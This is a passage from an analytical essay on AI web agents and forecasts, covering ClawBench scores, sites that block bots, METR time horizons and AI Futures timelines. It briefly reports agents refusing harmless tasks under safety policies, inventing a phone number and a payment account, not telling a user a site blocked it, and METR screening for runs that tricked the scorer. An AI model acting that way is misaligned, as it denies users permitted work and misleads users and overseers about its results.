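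An AI judge then compares the agent's run with the annotator's, using the video, screenshots, network traffic, and the agent's messages and clicks. It returns a pass or a fail. The agent may take a different route as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the eight models in the test, so the team had a human reviewer check its verdicts on two of the models. For Sonnet 4.6's own runs, the judge passed 51 and the reviewer passed 53, and they agreed on 93.5% of the tasks. That is good enough, and there is no sign that the judge favoured its own runs. For GPT-5.4, they agreed on 85.0% of the tasks, but only on failures. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs. GPT-5.4's total is probably about right, but the list of tasks it is supposed to have completed is unreliable.

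### The scores

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per attempt | Median time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 minutes |
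| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 8 minutes |

The annotators took a median of about four and a half minutes. Their runs show that each task can be done, but they aren't a human baseline. The team kept only tasks that an annotator could carry out in the recording set-up, so people succeed almost by definition. Ordinary internet users abandon plenty of forms and would surely score below 100%, but the reference runs don't measure how far below.

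At these success rates, Sonnet 4.6 cost about $22.50 per completed task and GLM-5 about $2.60. Results varied a lot by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any of the eight models, and none was completed by all eight.

Agents do much better on copies of websites than on live ones. According to *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the Pro model completed 274 of the 374 tasks (73.3%) in WebArena-Verified that require changing something on the site. That model is newer and its tasks were different, so the 40-point gap doesn't isolate how much harder the live web is. Zhang and colleagues also report that the models they tested had scored far higher on WebArena and OSWorld than in this test.

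"Completed" also doesn't always mean that the software captured a final order. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 runs, but the software blocked a final request in only 111, so at least nearly half of the passes had no order to inspect. The rules allow a pass when the agent has done all the required steps and is stopped at an accepted end point. For some tasks, including the Pad Thai, the blocking rule is a placeholder that can't match any request.

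A second edition with 130 new tasks is stricter. An agent passes only if the software captures the right kind of final request and a judge then confirms that its contents fulfil the instruction. In May 2026 the best of the first six models submitted a final request in 63 tasks and passed 24. The judge rejected the other 39 submissions, a failure rate that would be alarming in a real assistant. NAIL Group attributes this result to GLM-5.1, but TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard lists the same figures under "openrouter-owl-alpha", so it isn't clear which model achieved it.

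All of these models are old. In May, NAIL Group's page still listed 33.3% as the top score, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out months later. Astra did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the copied personal errands in the previous section, and it would be surprising if a current model still completed only a third of ClawBench. How much better it would do depends on why the older models failed, because even a more capable model can't complete a task on a site that blocks it.

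### Lack of ability and lack of permission

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled what went wrong, giving some runs more than one label. The rough sorting in the last column isn't theirs.

| What went wrong | Runs | Ability or permission |
|---|---|---|
| A robot check stopped the agent | 8 | Permission |
| The agent stopped before the final button | 7 | Mostly ability |
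| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Could be either |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | Ability |
| It repeated actions in a loop | 3 | Ability |
| It made up information | 2 | Ability |

The clearest ability failures happened on everyday tasks. Asked to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets on DoorDash, Sonnet 4.6 found the restaurant, filled the cart, concluded that "both items are correct" and reached the checkout, but never sent a valid order. On a skincare site, it put a cleanser and a serum in the bag, then stopped typing the delivery address in the middle of the street name. In a task involving the charity Make-A-Wish, it invented a phone number, and the judge still passed the run.

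A rental search on Zillow failed both because the site blocked the agent and because the agent responded badly. Zillow required GLM-5 to prove that it was human. The agent recognised the check but couldn't pass it, and went to another rental site, where it didn't submit any applications. It should have told the user that Zillow had blocked it.

If robot checks caused 8 in 26 of all Sonnet 4.6's failures, as they did in the sample, they account for about 31 of the 102, and the agent completed about 42% of the tasks on which no robot check stopped it. If every login problem was also a matter of permission, the figure rises to about half. These estimates are rough because the sample is so small. Even on the higher estimate, Sonnet 4.6 failed about half of the remaining tasks, which take a person less than five minutes each.

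GPT-5.4's 6.5% is much harder to interpret. Its median run had four tool calls and no network requests, so in at least half of its runs it never loaded a web page. It ended 85 of its 153 runs by quitting. The same model tied for first place on the business applications in *SaaS-Bench*, so it can use a browser. Some of the runs it quit may have been refusals, since Zhang and colleagues mention that agents turned down harmless tasks because of safety policies. Others may reflect a poor fit between the model and the harness. A refusal is also a lack of permission, but from the model's maker rather than the website. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.4 fills in a form correctly.

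*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) offers a more general explanation of the ability failures. It argues that agents can already click and type well enough, but struggle to know where to go and when to stop when they can see only the current page of a site. It proposes turning recordings of people's browsing into short written instructions for agents to consult. The ClawBench evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser tool calls in its failed runs and 64 in its successful ones, so it was not generally giving up early.

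### How many sites turn agents away

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, approached the question from the other side and tested the shops. They work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto. On 555 sites whose owners are publicly named clients of two payment processors, they tried to read the home page with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read it on 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites, and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

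Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) incidentally found a similar figure in *CAP*. They picked 139 popular websites for a benchmark and had to drop 31 (22%) because the sites blocked automated access or required a login.

Neither figure measures the share of errands on which an agent would be blocked. That share could be higher, because a home page is usually the easiest page to reach. Of the four large merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined in full, three refused the self-declared programs at the page with the actual offer. The share could also be lower, because an agent that works inside the user's own browser, with the user present, may get into places where an unknown program can't. Blocking on travel sites matters because booking a trip is the standard example of what agents are for.

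Researchers differ in how they count failures to access a website. *RADAR* (2026), a study of government websites, records a portal as "blocked" if it actively rejects automated visitors and as "inaccessible" if the tool or the server broke down. Benchmarks that report a single success rate count both as failures, along with the agent's own mistakes. Others remove difficult sites in advance, as Xu and colleagues did, which measures ability more fairly but makes the internet seem easier for agents to use than it is.

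Permission is also partly a legal question. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a retailer won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that operated inside customers' accounts, but a US federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026. The dispute was over whether the developer had to make the agent identify itself. The decision doesn't settle whether a retailer must serve a customer's software.

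An agent can also get stuck on a site that lets it in. One resort's rate page gave a nightly price that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. In a wider check of 330 online stores, only 18 published enough information to work out the full price. A person has the same problem but usually continues to the checkout to see the total or books anyway, while an agent needs to know whether its user would mind.

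### Which failures count against the forecast

Being blocked hardly matters for the weak version of the forecast, about short errands, because that version is a claim about skill, which researchers can test on copied sites. The wrong McNuggets and the invented phone number count fully against it. So does stopping before the final button, unless the user or the product's maker wanted the agent to ask first. On this evidence, the weak version was clearly false of early 2026 models on live sites, although the models were compared with annotators who had prepared the tasks, not with typical users.

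In the middle version of the forecast, agents handle a day's office work on live, unfamiliar sites with nobody watching. If a hotel site blocks the agent, the agent fails to book a trip that a human assistant would have booked. It seems right to count that as a failure no matter whose fault it is, but better models won't necessarily fix it. Website owners could let agents in within a year if they decide that agents bring in customers, or block them more firmly if they decide that agents bring in fraud. So anyone who predicts the middle version from a trend in test scores is also predicting, perhaps without noticing, what thousands of companies will allow.

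Blocked sites matter even less for the strong version of the forecast, in which agents hold whole jobs. An employer can give an agent an account on the company's own software, as it would for a new member of staff, though an agent doing the bookkeeping still has to get into the bank and tax office sites. Invented details matter far more, because an agent that regularly made up supplier details would ruin a company's accounts, while a made-up phone number on one charity form does little damage.

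Refusals count against a product that people can buy today, but they are weak evidence of how well AI will use the internet in 2031, because a company can change what its model refuses in the next release. The same is true when a model quits a task because it doesn't work well with the harness.

### Looking things up

Agents have a better record on tasks that only require reading, though early figures overstated it. By early 2025 developers were reporting success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager. Tianci Xue and colleagues doubted these figures, and for their paper *An Illusion of Progress?* they built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had human raters check the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Most of the other agents completed about 30%, no better than a simple agent from early 2024. The earlier scores were higher mainly because the tasks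 were easier and the automatic grading was lenient. The Online-Mind2Web scores are now out of date, but they show why it matters who graded a result. Later scores are also hard to compare with them. *Back to Basics*, for instance, uses 280 of the 300 tasks, leaving out sites that restrict its network, and warns that its numbers aren't comparable with those for the full set.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are very hard to find but easy to check. A question might describe a research paper only through scattered facts about where its authors studied. Human trainers who hadn't written the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours of searching. OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered 51.5% correctly at the time, and Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Few web tests have even a rough human baseline,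 and on this one agents are far ahead. The trainers weren't professional researchers, and most people would never spend two hours on such a puzzle. Even so, agents can clearly keep searching through hundreds of web pages, which people don't have the patience to do.

That advantage shrinks when the task needs several sites and awkward controls. Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 420 tasks on 108 sites, with about three sites per task. To choose a laptop in one task, the agent has to filter by price on one shop's site, check stock at two others, look for recurring complaints in the reviews and watch video reviews. Other actions include dragging a map or setting a date slider, and the agent also has to read charts and images. The best of eight agent systems succeeded on 8.0% of the tasks.

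Xu and colleagues had already removed the sites that block agents, so blocking explains little of that result. The tasks may explain part of it. Language models wrote them by combining functions of different websites. Reviewers threw out the contrived ones, but the remaining tasks still require, on average, about seven complex actions and four instances of visual reading. Few real shopping trips involve that much. An agent's failure on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence against the weak version of the forecast and somewhat better evidence against the middle version.

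Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, studied what happens after an agent finds the information it needs. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which the agent must produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In one, a teacher wants a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a dark orange title, five sections that each draw on a reliable source, and a picture on the right of each slide with a credit underneath. The researchers estimate that such tasks take a person over two hours.

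The best system was Comet, an AI browser from the company Perplexity, running Claude Opus 4.7. It fully completed three of the 110 tasks, all of them documents, and passed 64.7% of the individual checks. It scored 83% on facts that a program could match exactly and 65% on layout. One of its slide decks passed 59% of the checks but was unusable because its contents were visually jumbled. The same model in an open-source harness fully completed none of the tasks and passed 39.1% of the checks.

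The figure of three in 110 is probably a little harsh, though flaws in the checking don't excuse the unusable slides. When an expert reviewed 100 of the automatic verdicts, 18 were wrong. An average task has about 25 checks, and a checker that wrongly failed good work on only 5% of them would reject roughly 72% of flawless results (1 − 0.95²⁵). Gill and colleagues tuned the checks until a model answer passed, but another good answer might not. They didn't pay for a controlled human comparison, which would have cost about $5,000, so we don't know how many teachers would meet requirements such as crediting every picture.

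### AI browsers and shopping agents in use

Companies already sell such agents to the public. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, Perplexity followed with Comet, and OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that October. A user can ask any of them to carry out a task on a website and watch it work.

In December 2025, researchers at Perplexity and Harvard published the largest study of how people use these products, based on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet and its assistant. Productivity and workflow tasks, together with learning and research, made up 57% of the requests that involved an agent, and 55% of use was personal. The study is good evidence that people want these agents but very little evidence about whether the agents succeed, since the researchers classified what users asked for.

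Even a success rate from such data would be hard to compare with people's, because users soon learn what an agent is bad at and stop asking it to do those things. If they hand over only the tasks they expect to go well, an agent could succeed 95% of the time in daily use and still be unable to do most of what its users do online. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same tasks, chosen in advance.

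In a trial, Walmart offered about 200,000 products that ChatGPT users could buy without leaving the conversation. In March 2026 a Walmart executive, Daniel Danker, told *Wired* that shoppers completed these purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. This is a commercial result, but it could easily be mistaken for a test of the AI's ability. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that the provider of a large AI assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout that month and sent shoppers back to merchants' own checkouts.

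The trial is a bad sign for selling products inside a chat, but the AI didn't have to operate a website. The shopper chose the product and approved the order, and the software passed the order to Walmart. Shoppers may have wanted to see their basket, add other items and use their saved address. Walmart also didn't assign shoppers or products to the two routes at random, so some of the difference may come from which products were on sale in the chat. The result is relevant to forecasts that assistants will replace browsers, such as Suleyman's, but it is hardly evidence of whether an agent can make a purchase.

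### Agents left to run for weeks

A few groups have given agents an open-ended goal and let them get on with it. In AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, several models each have a computer and share a group chat, and the public can watch. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Later they organised an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. (Ajeya Cotra, whose predictions a later section covers, uses planning a party or a wedding as a yardstick for agents.)

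These projects include things that no benchmark has, such as strangers who don't reply and plans that fail over two weeks. They are also very hard to score. People gave the agents advice in the chat, and a human volunteer helped run the event. Some donors presumably gave because they found it charming to be asked by an AI, which would stop working once thousands of AIs were asking. Four students given the same month and the same laptops might have raised $200 or $20,000. Without that comparison, we know that the agents of 2025 could do something of this sort with help, but not whether they did it well.

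When an AI agent runs a shop, the shop's financial records give one measure of how well it did. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model searched the web for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat, while people restocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with under $800.

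The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar machine in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded the AI to give away most of the stock, including a PlayStation, and the machine ended more than $1,000 in the red.

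Profit alone is a poor measure of the models' ability, because the customers differed as much as the models did. Few shopkeepers have to serve a room of reporters who are trying to trick them for a story, and a human manager who could see the reporters' faces would probably have caught on by the time they had given away a second games console. To measure how far the AI lagged behind a human manager, somebody would have to put a person in charge of an identical fridge nearby, with the same budget and the same customers, and not tell the customers which fridge the person ran.

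## Dates projected from measured trends

Comparing an agent with a human shopkeeper would show how far behind the agent is now. To estimate when it will catch up, forecasters need to repeat the same measurement over several years and extend the trend. The measurement they use most is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting screenshots of METR's chart "to death", usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart measures something much narrower than the ability to replace office workers.

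### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks. It asks them to work as fast as they can and times them. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check each answer.

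METR then combines the times of the successful attempts using a geometric mean, so a task that took one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as a one-hour task. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

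Next, each AI model attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which p is 80%.

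In METR's data, β averages roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

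### The trend so far

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, based on a larger set of tasks than before. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks also affects the result. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set and more than an hour longer on the new one.

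The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters who cite seven, four or three months are therefore mostly using the same data with different start dates. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 380, a four-month one by about 33,000, and a three-month one by about a million. The longer record is less noisy, but it understates the current pace if progress did speed up in 2024.

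METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly all of them, the point where its curve would cross 50% lies beyond most of the data, and one faulty task can move it a long way. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay several specialists for days of work, which some of them won't finish. The estimate for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound and can't be used to tell whether growth sped up or slowed down afterwards.

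METR published an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of publicly available models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

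The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. An error that doubled every human time would double every horizon without changing the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

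Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart can still be a useful pattern, but it doesn't show that AI's underlying capability is improving at a constant rate.

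### From software to computer use

The forecast is about internet use, but the trend was measured on software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examines whether the trend holds elsewhere, using published scores from nine other benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. It reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

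Those figures are now out of date, and they were rough even at the time. Most published scores were a single percentage for a whole benchmark, so METR had to assume that success rates fell with task length as they do on software tasks. It described its uncertainty about OSWorld as high. Some of the gap may also have come from a narrow weakness, since the OSWorld paper reported that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Agents have largely overcome that problem, as the later failures on OSWorld 2.0 show.

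Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also argues that time horizons vary widely between tasks. At the time of writing, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld tasks that took people under two minutes, while AI could already find information in texts that would take people days to read. A model's time horizon is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of tasks.

A projection for computer use might start from how long benchmark tasks take people. Tasks in the first OSWorld took about two minutes, and those in OSWorld 2.0 take about 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. That is 48 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings. If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, they will need about 22 months to do as well on the long tasks as they did on the short ones. If it doubles every seven months, they will need about 39 months.

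METR's comparison put the horizon for computer use at very roughly two minutes in March 2025, so the faster growth rate gives a date of January 2027 and the slower one June 2028. Both dates are for a 50% success rate on copies of websites and desktops. The calculation assumes that the growth rate stays constant and that the time a task takes a human affects an agent's chance of success in the same way on both sets of tasks.

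The scores from June 2026 allow a rough test of the last assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the first OSWorld. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's software data, the model should have completed about 15% of tasks 48 times as long. It completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows. The same calculation predicts 11% for GPT-5.5, which scored 13.0%, and 13% for UI-Venus-2, which scored 2.8% but was limited to only 150 steps.

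Two of the formula's three predictions were reasonable, which is better than one might expect given that it was fitted to programming tasks. Task length can help forecasters estimate an agent's average performance across many varied tasks, but it is little help in predicting whether the agent can complete a particular one. Among the shorter OSWorld 2.0 workflows, the time a person needed was a poor guide to difficulty. For example, a person can deal in seconds with an approval that arrives mid-task, but the same approval can ruin an agent's work.

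The projection can also be compared with later events. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, 18 months after the starting point, and completed 48.7% of the workflows in Anthropic's own test on revised tasks. At face value, that score implies the full 48-fold increase in the horizon, with a doubling time of about 3.2 months. If half of the improvement since Opus 4.8 instead came from the changes to the test, the comparable score is about 35%, and the same slope gives a horizon of around 47 minutes and a doubling time of four months. If the horizon in March 2025 was actually four minutes, the two doubling times become about four and five months.

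Computer use has therefore probably kept up with the faster software trend so far. If its horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 12 minutes. This evidence comes from one family of benchmarks, though, and doesn't account for robot checks or reluctant website owners.

### The reliability objection

Epoch AI objects that a 50% horizon seems to measure the wrong thing, because users need agents that succeed far more than half the time. It notes that the horizon depends strongly on the required reliability.

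METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed a similar trend. In the 2025 paper, it was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The gap looked much the same for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 50% horizon on the older set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings. On this view, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% does not refute the forecast but delays it by about nine months if horizons double every four months, or 16 months if they double every seven.

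The reply holds only up to 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. But if the curve keeps its usual shape, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 7.7 doublings behind it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

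The difference greatly affects the middle version of the forecast, which requires agents that need no supervision. This projection assumes that agents can do 45 to 90 minutes of computer work with 50% reliability in September 2026, and that the target is 16 hours, or two working days. If the length of work they can do doubles every four to seven months, they reach the target at 50% reliability between late 2027 and spring 2029, at 80% between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and at 99% only between 2030 and late 2033. The 99% dates depend on the part of the curve with the least data, so they are useful mainly for showing that a stricter reliability standard can add a delay lasting most of a five-year forecast.

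Failures cluster on METR's tasks, as they do on OSWorld. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it does reliably can hand those over without much worry. This is useful for short, repeated errands, but much less so when every assignment is new, because the user doesn't know in advance which group a task falls into.

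### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate model to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than do without it. This milestone concerns programming rather than web use, but the group expects automated programming to speed up AI research, which would then produce AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such AI could do nearly everything that people do online.

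The model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The projected date depends on how much of it an Automated Coder requires, which the authors infer from a measured trend they call an anchor. Until 2026 the anchor was METR's time horizon. They chose a horizon that an Automated Coder would need and worked out how much effective compute would produce it.

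Small changes in these inputs move the date a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. From an 80% horizon of three hours, with 2,000 hours in a working year, constant doubling every 5.5 months would reach three working years in about 60 months, while doubling every four months would reach one working year in about 38. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

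Those medians are earlier than the simple sum because the model allows each doubling to take less time than the last. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it can change the result enormously. They also say it isn't clear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two more anchors in August.

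The authors' preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the uplift is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. They assume this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the method gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

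The required uplift is less uncertain than the required time horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR experiment found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and work without it. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4, but the authors think staff probably exaggerate. Constant exaggeration would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level, but staff could easily have become more enthusiastic as the tools became popular.

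The remaining anchor is AI companies' revenue. It is easier to count than productivity and reflects what customers will pay for outside a test, but it also depends on prices, competition and marketing. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which is strong evidence of demand, but that demand could be for a product that can replace a programmer or for one that only helps one.

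The three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement should count for slightly less than agreement among three independent measurements, because success in the same coding products pushes all three up. The authors then combined the anchors with their own judgment. Although the three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, their medians span more than two years: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

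### A surprise in November

On 5 November METR published a report on AI research inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI's help with the research. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it on average, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

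Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. In response, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and also extended several simpler trends. The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would prefer its AI researchers to a team of the world's best human ones. The simpler methods mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

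Taken literally, this would fulfil even the strong version of the forecast, about whole remote jobs, within two years. The evidence behind the change is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying they could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of their change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

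The model gave a probability under 4% to something that seems to have happened within three months, which is good reason both to revise its dates and to trust the revised dates less. The authors list possible explanations for the error but say they couldn't reach strong conclusions, so they have revised the model without yet identifying what was wrong with it.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

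Every projection in this section extends a trend that depends on companies' spending. AI has improved partly because companies have used much more computing power each year and hired more researchers to find better methods. 80,000 Hours argues that both can keep growing at about their recent pace until around 2030, but probably not for long after that. Its article therefore expects either very capable AI by the early 2030s or a marked slowdown.

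The argument is mostly that repeated multiplication quickly runs into physical and financial limits. If the cost of the largest training run triples every year, a run that costs $1 billion now will cost $81 billion in four years and about $2.2 trillion in seven. Investors might pay $81 billion, but $2.2 trillion would be a sizeable part of the world economy. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. A field can double its research staff several times while it is small, but eventually it starts to run out of suitable people.

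Growth from scaling up reinforcement learning may slow sooner. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI, because a few more years at the present rate would bring a lot of progress.

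AI itself could overcome the limit on researchers. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI already supplies a good deal of research labour. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since "other inputs" can include things besides training compute. Still, the more spending has driven the acceleration, the more the acceleration will depend on spending continuing to grow.

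A slowdown in 2030 would affect some versions of a forecast for about 2031 much more than others. At recent rates, agents would reach a 50% success rate on day-long computer tasks before 2030. They would reach 99% in 2030 at the earliest, when growth in the inputs would be getting harder to sustain. The compute argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that agents will be dependable without supervision by 2031 than to doubt that they will be impressive.

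### Tidy tasks and messy work

The main dispute about these projections is whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. Tidy tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while messy ones involve unclear requests, other people, and results that nobody can judge straight away. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 paper, and METR later found that scores drop substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

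One reason to expect progress to carry over to messy work is that METR's cross-domain comparison found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, though levels of ability varied widely. If messy work lags by a fixed factor, even one as large as in the 48-fold example, exponential growth soon makes up the difference. Recent progress in computer use, where AI seemed surprisingly weak in early 2025, supports this.

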